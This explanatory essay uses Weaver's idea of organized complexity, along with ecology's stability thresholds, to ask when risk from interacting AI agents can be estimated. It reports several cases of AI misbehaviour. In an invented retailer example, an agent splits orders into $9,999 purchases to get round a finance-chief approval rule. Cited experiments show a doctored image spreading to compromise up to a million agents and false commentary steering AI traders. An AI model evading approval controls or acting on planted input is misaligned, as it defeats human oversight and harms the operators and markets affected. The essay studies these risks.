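# Can AI risk be estimated when systems are neither simple nor statistically regular?

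## What did Warren Weaver mean by organized complexity?

Organized complexity is a class of scientific problems in which many factors depend on one another as parts of a whole, so that neither a short equation nor an average describes what they do together. The term comes from Warren Weaver's essay *Science and Complexity*, published in *American Scientist* in 1948. Weaver was a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation who had headed the Applied Mathematics Panel during the Second World War (Wirth, 2004). He contrasted organized complexity with two classes of problems that science already knew how to handle. Problems of simplicity have two to four variables and can be solved with a formula. Problems of disorganized complexity have very many parts that behave erratically one by one but have regular averages.

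Weaver's distinction has come up again in work on artificial intelligence. Companies now run multi-agent systems, in which AI systems act on one another or on a shared environment. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Weaver's classes in describing the settings where AI now works. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) discusses whether a society of AI agents would be more or less predictable than a human one, without settling the question. Estimating the risk from such a society numerically requires knowing which of Weaver's classes the problem belongs to, because formulas and averages work for only two of them.

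### The billiard table

Weaver explained the classes with billiard balls. Put one ivory ball on a table, and nineteenth-century dynamics gives its position at every later moment. Two or three balls are surprisingly harder, but a mathematician can still manage them. With ten or fifteen in motion at once, as in pool, the calculation becomes unmanageable, although the law that governs each collision is exactly as well known as before. What runs out is labour. (Computers now supply the labour, but tiny errors in the starting positions still grow with every collision and soon spoil the forecast.)

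Weaver then imagined a large table with millions of balls, where the problem becomes easy again. Nobody can trace one particular ball, but an observer can calculate averages using statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of gases from the motion of their molecules. These include the average number of balls that hit a given stretch of rail per second, the average distance a ball travels before another strikes it, and the average number of collisions it has per second. The answers get more precise as the number of balls increases.

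Now suppose someone lines the balls up in a row parallel to one rail and starts them all along parallel paths at right angles to the row. They never collide, and they never touch two of the four rails. There are as many balls as before, but the statistical methods fail because they need the balls to be scattered and moving irregularly. If the balls also share one speed, a stretch of rail takes all its hits in a single instant and then none until the row comes back. The average number of hits per second is still correct, but it doesn't match the count in any actual second. Weaver did not class the row as organized complexity, and it is a simple problem, since one ball's path is enough to work out the others. It does show that having a huge number of parts doesn't guarantee that statistical methods will work.

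Weaver wrote that the problems science had neglected are distinguished by their organization, because they involve "a sizable number of factors which are interrelated into an organic whole". They often have a considerable number of variables, and their importance does not depend mainly on that number being moderate. He called it tempting but oversimplified to say that science had gone from problems with two variables to problems with an astronomical number and skipped those in between.

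Weaver's first examples come from biology. He asked what makes an evening primrose open when it does, and why one substance is a poison when another, with the same atoms in mirror-image arrangement, is harmless. The poison may be his clearest example, since any average over the atoms is the same for both substances and so cannot explain the difference. His examples from economics and politics include the price of wheat, which depends on many interrelated factors, and the problem of stabilizing a currency. He also included explaining how a labour union behaves, which he wrote requires more than "the mathematics of averages".

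Many later readers have mistakenly defined organized complexity by size. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, credits Weaver with identifying a gap at "medium numbers of components". Wirth describes a "moderate number of variables", and *Next-Generation Simulation Illuminates Scientific Problems of Organised Complexity* (2024) places the number of variables between the two extremes, though it also mentions organization. Weaver's own phrase, "a great middle region", contributed to the mistake. There are also counterexamples among small systems. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2026) gives the case of land combat, which has few agents but is still unpredictable because each of them is intelligent. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that complexity in AI governance comes from the coupling between actors who adapt to incentives, not from scale alone.

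### Why averages work, and when they stop

Weaver's everyday example of disorganized complexity was life insurance. A company can't predict when any one customer will die, but it can predict quite dependably how many will die in a year. Weaver left out the arithmetic behind this. Suppose N independent quantities each have variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Because the quantities are independent, their variances add, so their sum has variance Nσ². The mean is the sum divided by N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N², so the mean has variance σ²/N. Its typical error, the square root of the variance, is σ/√N, which shrinks as N grows.

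Suppose each of an insurer's customers has a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year. With 100 customers, the insurer should expect one death, give or take one, which is too uncertain a basis for setting a premium. With a million, it should expect 10,000 deaths, give or take about 100, so the error is only 1 per cent of the total. The insurer needs no theory of why people die. Weaver thought it important that the method works just as well for events nobody understands individually as it does for billiard balls, where the theory of a single impact is exact.

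That calculation assumes that customers' deaths are independent. An epidemic that kills many customers in the same year makes their deaths correlated, so having more customers no longer averages out the variation. The same would be true of AI systems that all make the same mistake at once.

Weaver's own example doesn't require strict independence, though. His billiard balls collide all the time, but the averages still hold because the collisions keep scattering the balls and no lasting pattern builds up. So a problem can fall into the third class when interaction creates or sustains a pattern, but not merely because its parts interact.

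In a chapter of Klir's collection *Trends in General System Theory* (1972), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much information such dependence can add to the description of a system. His method can be applied to 1,000 switches, each either on or off. If no switch affects another, an observer can describe what the system is able to do by recording which of the two positions each switch can take. That takes 2 bits per switch, or 2,000 bits. If the position of each switch may depend on all the others, the observer has to record whether each joint state of the 1,000 switches can occur. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states, so the description takes about 10³⁰⁰ bits. Ashby compared this with a physical limit of roughly 10⁷⁰ bits on what any computer made of matter could process, even one weighing tons and running for centuries.

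This is the worst case. Real systems have far fewer links, and the links follow rules. Weaver made a similar point about the price of wheat, which depends on many factors that are related in a complicated but far from haphazard way. Averaging fails because of this organization, but a better method could find patterns in it.

### Weaver's two hopes

Weaver wanted science to learn to deal with these problems within fifty years, and two wartime developments made him optimistic. The first was the electronic computer, which he expected to carry out calculations that had been too long to attempt and to prompt new methods of analysis. The second was the "mixed team" of operations analysis, in which specialists from unrelated fields worked together on one military question. British teams had included an endocrinologist and an X-ray crystallographer.

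Weaver's example was the convoys that took troops and supplies across the Atlantic. The planners had to consider the number of naval vessels, the habits of submarines, and how reliable a lookout was when tired, sick or bored. They had to decide whether convoys should be large or small, and whether they should zigzag, which exposed them to attack for longer, or run straight and fast. Weaver reported that such teams got useful answers to certain problems of organized complexity. These decisions required comparing plans, and a planner can sometimes tell which plan is better without knowing the probability that a given ship will sink.

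Weaver's fifty years ended in 1998. *Disconnected, fragmented, or united?* (2015), a review of network science, judges that a science of organized complexity emerged as Weaver predicted, but in parallel efforts that are hard to reconcile. In 2004, Wirth expressed surprise that understanding had not advanced further, but remained optimistic for Weaver's reasons.

### Medium numbers and pattern predictions

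Gerald Weinberg, a computer scientist who wrote on general systems theory (the search for principles common to systems of every kind), built on the same three regions in *An Introduction to General Systems Thinking* (1975). He described the third as too complex for analysis and "too organized for statistics", and called its members medium-number systems, a name that reintroduces size, which Weaver had set aside. He added a Law of Medium Numbers, by which we should expect large fluctuations and departures from any theory more or less regularly in such systems. This law is a warning without a mathematical proof, unlike the law of large numbers, which is a theorem about averages, as Cook (2010) points out in *The Law of Medium Numbers*. The warning is useful for estimating risk because it means that these systems normally produce surprises that break the model.

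In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), the economist Friedrich Hayek credited Weaver and defined organized complexity more sharply. In organized complexity, a structure's character depends on how its elements are connected, as well as on their properties and how often they occur. Statistics about the elements therefore cannot replace information about each one. Predicting a particular event would require full information about every element. Without it, an economist can make only "pattern predictions" about the general features of the structure that will form.

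Hayek's main example was the market. An economist can state the conditions under which supply and demand will match across an economy, but nobody can calculate the prices and wages that would achieve this, because they depend on facts scattered among all the people who trade. Hayek thought a pattern prediction still has content because observation could prove it false. He held that unemployment comes from distorted relative prices and wages, and said this would be refuted if a general rise in wages, with the money supply constant, led to no unemployment.

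Weaver expected computers to make the third class of problems tractable. Hayek thought a computer could easily fill in the formulas once somebody had the facts, but that getting the facts was the step that fails, sometimes permanently. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a later study of Hayek's method, adds that the model itself may be incomplete, in which case even all the data would not yield a full explanation. Hayek's demand for full information looks too strict as a general rule, because weather forecasters predict particular storms days ahead from measurements that miss nearly all of the atmosphere. Researchers have to find out how much information is enough in each field.

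### Problems, not things

The main difficulty with Weaver's scheme is that readers tend to use it to classify things, when it is a classification of problems. His own examples show that questions about the same human bodies can belong to different classes. Predicting how many people in a large population will die next year is a problem of disorganized complexity, which insurers solve. Explaining what ageing consists of biochemically is on his list of organized problems. Calculating how long a body takes to fall from a given height needs little more than a formula.

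In his chapter in Klir's collection, Weinberg explains how a problem becomes simple. The solar system contains a vast number of bodies, and if every combination of them mattered, 100,000 bodies would give about 10 to the power of 30,000 relationships. Newton ignored the small bodies, and the ten that remain give about 1,000 relationships. His law of gravitation lets astronomers consider the bodies two at a time, which leaves 45 relationships, and only about ten of those matter because the sun outweighs everything else combined. Each step is an approximation that happens to work for planetary orbits. Ignoring the small bodies would ruin the study of a beehive, where the queen is essential but makes up a tiny part of the total mass.

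The approximations can also fail in orbit. Echo was a satellite made as a large inflated sphere, and after a few months the usual gravitational equations no longer predicted its orbit accurately. The programmers eventually realized that sunlight was pushing it off course, a force that orbital calculations normally leave out. Weinberg concluded that mechanics is the study of the systems for which its approximations work. Decades later, a reader of his blog suggested that medium-number systems might be called imperfect, and Weinberg answered in *medium number systems* (2011) that the imperfection is in our understanding of them. Ryan similarly argues that a systems approach is one perspective on the world, and that nobody should treat "being a system" as an objective property of part of it.

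Whether we can estimate a probability for an organized system therefore depends on the question. The operator of a network of AI agents may be able to forecast the average number of requests per hour, as with calls at Weaver's telephone exchange, but have no idea whether one agent's error will spread to the rest. The label "organized" is also provisional, since Weinberg allowed that existing methods might solve some problems in the third region if people applied them with more imagination.

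### What a risk estimate states

A risk estimate gives the likelihood and size of a harm. A full estimate gives, for every size of loss, the probability that the loss over some period will exceed it. An insurer can produce one if its customers' losses are independent. When nobody can produce a full estimate, a weaker statement may still be true and useful. A bound gives a maximum or minimum for the probability. A ranking orders arrangements by how dangerous they are without giving a figure for any of them, which is enough to choose between two convoy plans. A threshold is the value of some condition, such as the number of links between the parts, beyond which the system's behaviour changes sharply. This is close to what Hayek meant by a pattern prediction, since it leaves open when the change will happen and which part will fail first.

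Agent-based simulation is one way to arrive at such statements. The modeller chooses rules for many individual actors, runs them on a computer and records what they produce together. Scenario analysis means working out what follows from a specified course of events, whether or not that course is given a probability. A reference class is a set of past cases used to predict a new one. The prediction is based on how often an outcome occurred in those cases, called the base rate, and assumes that the new case resembles them in the ways that matter.

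## Are populations of interacting AI systems organized in this sense?

Averages fail when a system has a lasting pattern, and in a population of AI agents such a pattern has three likely causes. The agents may behave alike, so that their errors coincide. They may act on a shared environment, such as a market price, and then react to the change they caused. They may also adapt to one another, so that earlier records describe behaviour they have since dropped. Some AI safety researchers apply Weinberg's phrase "too organized for statistics" more broadly, to complex systems in general, including AI systems. They argue that much of statistics assumes independent parts, while the parts of these systems depend on one another. But dependence alone is not enough, since Weaver's billiard balls also interact and averages still describe them.

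All three appear in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long catalogue of risks from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Hammond and colleagues divide failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where they should compete). They also list seven risk factors, including network effects and destabilising dynamics. They give no probabilities, and write that estimating how likely and severe these risks are will take new methods.

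### Correlated errors

The insurer's formula in the previous section assumed independence. Suppose instead that there are N agents, that each one's error has variance s², and that the errors of any two agents have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's error says nothing about the size or direction of another's on average, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together. The variance of the sum is now Ns² plus an extra rs² for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

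(1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The part divided by N shrinks as the population grows, but r·s² stays the same. With s = 1 and 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01. If r is 0.1 instead, the standard deviation is about 0.32, the same as for ten independent agents, and adding more agents would barely reduce it.

Correlations between AI systems can be much higher than 0.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same language model (the kind of text-generating system behind most current AI agents). By the formula above, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents got 67.6 per cent of its questions right, and a single agent working alone got 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

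Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority on about 95 per cent of questions. The models in the study were far from independent. Those that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

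Some published correlations overstate how much models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline. Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more often than expected by chance, even if nothing else connects them. Someone trying to fix the models needs to know whether their errors coincide because of shared flaws or because of the questions and the way error is measured. This matters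 less to an insurer, because simultaneous losses cost the same whatever their cause.

### Does correlation grow with capability?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether better models behave more alike. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They ran each model five times on each scenario and averaged its answers. A trader who sees a price of $100 and a fair value of $120 should buy, and buying pushes the price towards the fair value. For each model, they fitted a line relating trade size to the gap and kept the remainder, the part of the trade that the gap does not explain. They then calculated how strongly the remainders correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models.

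Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general tests unrelated to finance: Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. A regression on the pair's average capability and whether the same company made both models explained 47.5 per cent of the variation in correlation using Arena scores and 58.0 per cent using MMLU-Pro. They also calculated that the variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010 (the r·s² in the formula) however many models they combined, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Averaging could therefore reduce the typical deviation by at most about 30 per cent.

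This is suggestive, but the sample is small. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and one unusual model could affect more than a quarter of the data. An ordinary significance test assumes the pairs are independent, but they share models. Ross and colleagues also found no significant effect of sharing a company, and concluded that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlation. But their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to show that the provider makes no difference.

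The researchers removed only the response to the price gap, so the remainder can include sensible responses to the price trend or the analysts' views as well as errors. Better models may therefore agree more partly because they read the scenario correctly. Averaging five answers also removed much of each model's randomness, so single trades by the same models would probably be less correlated than these averages.

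Correlation alone doesn't put a problem in Weaver's third class. If the correlation r stays at 0.1 every year, an insurer cannot average the variation away, but it can measure it, hold a larger reserve, and still assign a probability to every size of loss. This method fails when r depends on what the agents are doing or reading, because a value measured in calm conditions will then be wrong in a crisis.

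### A market that reverses

The same researchers then built a simulated market for a single asset, with AI traders, "noise traders" who bought and sold at random, and a market maker who quoted prices. They set the asset's true value at 100, raised it to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and cut it to 90 after two thirds. The traders placed orders in every round, and the price rose or fell with the balance of buying and selling. The price was a shared environment because each trader's order changed it and every trader saw the new price in the next round.

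Prices became more accurate each time AI traders replaced more of the noise traders, for all three models tested, each in its own market. With only AI traders, the average distance between price and true value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three by both general tests, but it traded the most cautiously and so corrected the price most slowly. The feedback in these runs was helpful because a low price led the AI traders to buy, which raised the price.

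Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all falsely claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. This time, accuracy got worse as the AI share rose. When all the traders were AI systems, the pricing error was five to seven times what it was with noise traders alone. Only 68 per cent of Gemini's orders, 54 per cent of Haiku's and 42 per cent of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction. When the commentary was vague and mixed instead, the figure was 100 per cent for all three.

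The market's rules were the same in both conditions, but changing one shared input reversed the effect of adding AI traders. An analyst who saw only the ordinary runs would have concluded that more AI traders make the market safer, and more data from such runs would have made the analyst more confident. This reversal is the study's best evidence that AI populations can pose problems of organized complexity.

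This evidence comes from a very simple market. Ross and colleagues ran each condition five times in the first market experiment and three times in the one with false commentary. The commentary told the traders what to do, so the result may partly reflect obedience to instructions. The researchers varied the share of AI traders but didn't test how the results change with population size, so the market doesn't test the variance formula. They also report that correlation across model families in the simulation arose mainly because all the agents started with the same portfolio and so ran out of cash or stock at similar times, whereas real traders start with different holdings.

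The simulation supports a conditional projection, a statement of what will happen if given assumptions hold. If AI traders dominate a market and all receive the same persuasive falsehood, prices are likely to get worse. Turning this into a probability would require knowing how often such a falsehood reaches most of the traders at once, which the simulation does not measure.

On 6 May 2010, feedback between automated traders contributed to a crash in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that, according to later studies, high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause this "flash crash" but did make it worse. Those programs were much simpler than today's language models, so agents don't need to be sophisticated for their interactions to worsen a crisis.

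Harm can also spread from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one doctored image, passed along in routine exchanges, could compromise a network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, for example, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. The average agent's chance of failing before the image arrives is almost no help in estimating this risk, which depends on who sends images to whom.

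### Do AI agents adapt to one another?

Adaptation would be a more serious obstacle to statistics than correlation, because it changes the behaviour that the statistics describe. In theory, it can easily make a system unstable. For example, a single program using Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards which actions to take, will settle on the best strategy under modest conditions. Several such programs with partly conflicting goals can keep adjusting to one another in cycles and never settle. In some mathematical models, chaos becomes the normal result as the number of learners grows. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems.

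The largest real population that researchers have studied is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no adaptation there. They checked whether an agent's later posts moved closer in meaning to its own earlier posts with the most votes, and got nearly the same results when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote afterwards. The average content of the site settled within days, while individual posts stayed varied. In these respects, Moltbook looks much more like Weaver's large billiard table than like an organized whole.

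Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 148,000 agents on the same site. They report that agents posted more after receiving many votes, that communities developed recurring styles of post, and that early hostility in a discussion made later hostility more likely. Part of the disagreement arises because Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote about, while Feng and colleagues measured how much they posted. The evidence on posting is weaker because it relies on the share of an agent's posts that came after its most popular one. That share could exceed half even if agents didn't react to votes, for example if votes were most plentiful in the site's busy first days.

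One episode in the MoltNet data is harder to dismiss as evidence of organization. On 9 February 2026, agents published 356,389 posts in the format of a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, 96 per cent of that day's posts. Averages over the site's first two weeks would not have predicted this. It is unclear whether the agents were copying one another. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites a security investigation which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, so a few thousand owners with the same idea could have produced the surge.

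Over a longer period, activity on the site was surprisingly regular. De Marzo and colleagues followed about 185,000 active agents for eight months. The rate of new comments on a post fell roughly in inverse proportion to its age, and did so in much the same way for posts from seven different months. But the averages depend heavily on rare cases. Only 0.49 per cent of posts had at least 100 comments, but these posts held about 62 per cent of all comments. A random sample of 100 posts has about a 61 per cent chance of including none of them, and an estimate of a typical day's discussion based on such a sample would be far too low.

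Moltbook is therefore evidence that large populations of AI agents are not always organized. But it is weak evidence about markets or power grids, because its agents share no budget or price and have little reason to respond to one another.

### Risks that averages can handle

Many practical questions about AI populations are statistical, like those in life insurance. A company that wants to know how often its customer-service model will give a harmful answer can test a sample of conversations and extrapolate, provided the customers don't know one another and each conversation starts afresh. A fault in the model affects every conversation, but the sample will reflect that as long as the model and the mix of questions stay the same.

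Statistics can even estimate the risk from rare queries that are unusually likely to produce harm. If F is the share of queries whose chance of a harmful answer is below some threshold, and queries arrive independently, the chance that at least one of the next n is above the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. When 99.99 per cent of queries are below the threshold, a company that receives 10,000 queries has a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one above it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests a forecast of this kind on 309 queries, each in 25 paraphrases. Estimates from 30 per cent of these 7,725 queries reliably predicted the risk in the other 70 per cent.

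Both groups of queries came from the same pool, which makes the task easier than forecasting next year's. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which projects how risk grows as more people use a model, states the hope that past queries will resemble future ones "for many kinds of risks". That is reasonable for ordinary customers, but much less so when the queries come from attackers or from other AI agents that change their requests after seeing the answers.

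### Small pipelines

Other systems are small enough to trace. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. The report was written for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. In one of its invented examples, a manufacturer uses four agents, and the forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The other agents don't question the figure they receive. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent reorganises the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks.

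This failure is expensive but close to a problem of simplicity. The operator knows who passes information to whom, and can insert the wrong figure into a test copy of the system and add up the cost. The operator can also measure how often the forecasting agent misreads charts, and multiply that rate by the cost to get an expected loss. Hammond and colleagues found steady decay along a chain when they had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles and tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of decline was constant, each rewrite removed about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers.

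Reid and colleagues warn that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", even under a single operator. They list six ways for such systems to fail, including agents that share a blind spot because they run on the same model and agents that talk one another into a false consensus. They advise simulating the system many times and multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor, chosen by judgement, to allow for the difference between simulation and reality. If the simulation produces no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, so they also recommend deliberately trying to break the system. A standard statistical bound would also help. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the simulated failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and can apply the safety factor to that figure.

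*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) presents a formula that predicts how well a group of agents will perform from a few measurements of how they coordinate, such as how many messages they exchange and how much they multiply one another's errors. The formula accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in cases that were not used to fit it, which is useful for choosing between designs but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

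Even a system of two agents can be hard to trace. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer has one agent that tries to keep products in stock and another that tries to limit the cash tied up in inventory. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays its orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The operator knows both agents' goals exactly, but a loss rate measured one week would be out of date by the next.

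### A test for sorting questions

The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* suggests that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, may suit a few agents whose every interaction has high stakes, while complex systems theory may suit very large numbers of interactions that each matter little. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't settle which of Weaver's classes a question belongs to. A million small conversations may be independent, in which case ordinary averages are enough, while the retailer's two agents have few interactions and may still produce a pattern that nobody planned.

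A better test is to examine how the answer behaves. The first step is to state the harm, the population and the period, because questions about the same agents can fall into different classes. Up to three checks follow.

1. Trace the harm. If someone can follow it from agent to agent, and the agents' rules stay fixed while it travels, the question is one of simplicity. The estimate comes from combining the steps.
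2. If tracing fails, compare group sizes. Calculate the daily rate of harm for 100 agents and for 10,000, and see how much each rate varies from day to day. If the agents are independent and conditions are steady, the rate for the larger group should vary only a tenth as much. If it varies more than that, the agents' errors are probably correlated, and the leftover variation gives an estimate of r·s².
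3. Change the connections. Keep the same agents, but alter who deals with whom or what they all read, in a test copy if necessary. If the rate and its variation stay about the same, the question is one of disorganized complexity, and past frequencies are a fair guide even when the agents are correlated. If either changes sharply, the question is one of organized complexity.

The manufacturer's misread chart passes the first check. A forecast of how many customers will receive a wrong price next month fails it, because nobody can trace millions of conversations. That forecast is usually a problem of disorganized complexity. Estimating the chance that AI traders will all sell at once next year is a problem of organized complexity, because changing what the traders read in the simulated market was enough to turn correct orders into wrong ones.

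The third check is the hardest because testers will try only a few of the enormous number of possible changes. Ross and colleagues' traders would have looked safe to anyone who tried only the vague commentary. One change that matters is enough to show that a question is organized, but testers who find none have shown only that the averages hold under the conditions they tried.

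## What can ecologists estimate about communities of interacting species?

For more than fifty years, ecologists have worked on a version of the third check above, which keeps the parts of a system the same and changes the connections between them. Here the parts are species that eat, pollinate or compete with one another. This work has produced thresholds, rankings of arrangements by stability, and forecasts that are useful for days or weeks, but seldom the probability that a particular lake or fishery will collapse.

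### May's threshold

In 1970, M. R. Gardner and W. Ross Ashby simulated systems of 4, 7 or 10 variables on a computer, with links placed at random. Their results suggested that such systems are stable when few of the possible links exist, but suddenly become unstable when the share of links passes a certain level. Two years later Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, calculated that level for systems with a large number of species.

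May started with a community at equilibrium and asked whether it would return there after a small disturbance. He assumed that each species would recover if it were alone, and chose the unit of time so that its deviation shrinks at a rate of 1. He then added interactions. Each species responds to m others on average. Each effect is a random number, as likely to be positive as negative, and a is its typical size (the square root of the average squared effect). If xᵢ is the deviation of species i from its equilibrium and bᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on it, then

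dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ

The −xᵢ term pulls the species back, while the sum passes on its neighbours' disturbances. Variances add here as they did for the insurer's customers, so if each neighbour deviates by about one unit, the sum has variance m·a² and a typical size of a√m. The community becomes unstable roughly when a√m exceeds 1, the strength of the pull.

The exact argument treats any small disturbance as a combination of patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at a rate that comes from an eigenvalue of the matrix of effects. In a large random matrix, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius a√m in the complex plane. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of the theory, connects this result with Girko's circular law. Each species' own recovery moves the disc one unit to the left, so the most persistent pattern grows at a rate of a√m − 1. The community is stable if this rate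 is negative, or equivalently if m·a² is less than 1.

With 10 links per species, the critical strength is 1/√10, or about 0.32. With 20 links it is about 0.22. A community whose links have a strength of 0.25 would therefore be stable with 10 links per species and unstable with 20, even though no single species or link had become more dangerous. In large communities, the probability of stability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within a narrow range around the critical strength. May concluded that the more links a species has, the weaker those links should be, a pattern the ecologist Ramón Margalef had already observed in many ecosystems.

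The threshold is precise because May made the interactions random. A large random matrix has predictable overall properties for the same reason that a large group of insured people has a predictable number of deaths. May applied the statistics of disorganized complexity to the links between species. But his result describes nearly all randomly assembled communities, and natural communities are not assembled at random.

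### Real food webs

The Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group, points out that May's result is hard to reconcile with the many species that live together in dense networks of interactions. The usual reply is that real food webs have a structure that random ones lack.

May gave an example of this, using Gardner and Ashby's calculations. Almost no communities with 12 species and 15 per cent of the possible links were stable. When the links connected species only within three separate groups of four, 35 per cent of communities were stable. The whole community is stable only if all three groups are, so each group must have been stable about 70 per cent of the time. The average number of links per species was the same in both arrangements, so m·a² cannot explain the difference. The threshold is sharp only in large systems, and a group of four can be stable by chance. By May's formula, dividing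 a community into very large groups would not make it more stable if each species kept the same number and strength of links.

Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out how the threshold depends on the type of interaction. In May's random communities, the effect of species A on species B is unrelated to the effect of B on A. When A eats B, the two effects have opposite signs. More prey leads to more predators, which eat the extra prey and so counteract the original increase. Between mutualists (species that benefit each other, such as a plant and its pollinator), an increase in either species increases the other, which amplifies the disturbance.

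These differences are large. Allesina and Tang simulated 1,000 communities of each type and size, and recorded the largest number of species at which at least half the communities were stable. The figures below are for communities where each pair of species has a 10 per cent chance of interacting and the typical interaction strength is 0.5.

| Type of community | Largest number of species |
|---|---|
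| Predators and prey, linked at random | 314 |
| Predators and prey, in a realistic food web | 149 |
| Random effects, as in May's model | 50 |
| Competitors | 17 |
| Mutualists | 16 |
| Mutualists, nested | 9 |

May's formula gives a limit of 40 species for the random case, so it is somewhat too strict at this size. The realistic food webs came from the niche model, a standard method for generating them, and their structure halved the limit. Nesting, where the partners of specialist species are a subset of the partners of generalists, also reduced the limit, because the generalists have more links than average. Many ecologists had expected both food-web structure and nesting to increase stability. Allesina and Tang also found that having mostly weak links makes predator–prey webs less stable when the overall variance of link strengths is held fixed. Weak links are common in nature, and Allesina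 and Tang suggested that weak links and food-web structure might be stabilizing in combination, even though each is destabilizing alone.

All these results concern local stability, the return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. An unstable community will leave its equilibrium, but it might then settle into regular cycles, or lose one species and keep the rest. Allesina and Tang acknowledge that ecologists believe natural systems operate far from a steady state. To apply the threshold to a real community, an ecologist would also have to measure how strongly each species affects the others.

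The ranking of communities by how much complexity they tolerate is more robust than the threshold at which they become unstable. Whatever the distribution of interaction strengths, predator–prey communities tolerate more complexity than random ones, and random ones tolerate more than an even mixture of competition and mutualism. The mathematics applies to any system of differential equations at equilibrium, which is why researchers have also tried ecological models on banks. AI agents that keep changing how they respond to one another don't meet that condition.

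### Warnings before a tipping point

An ecologist who cannot measure every link might still detect that a community is close to its threshold, because disturbances fade more slowly near it. In May's model, the slowest-fading disturbance shrinks at a rate of 1 − a√m. The rate falls from 0.5 when a√m is 0.5 to 0.1 when a√m is 0.9, so the disturbance takes five times as long to fade. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and expect it before many kinds of tipping point.

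Slow recovery should be visible in ordinary records. Suppose that at each measurement a population retains a fraction φ of its previous deviation from equilibrium, and that random events add a new deviation with variance s². The variance V then settles where V = φ²V + s², which gives V = s²/(1 − φ²). If recovery slows so that φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from about 1.3s² to 5.3s². The correlation between successive measurements, called the autocorrelation, equals φ, so it rises too. Rising variance and autocorrelation are the most common early-warning signals. Ecologists can calculate them without a model of the community, but the signals don't give a date or a probability.

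Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested early warning signs on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They added 42 largemouth bass, a top predator, to the 39 adults already there, in three batches over two summers. The bass bred, and small plankton-eating fish declined. For most of 2009, more than a year before the food web had finished changing, the variance of chlorophyll (a measure of algae) was much higher in this lake than in a nearby comparison lake that bass already dominated.

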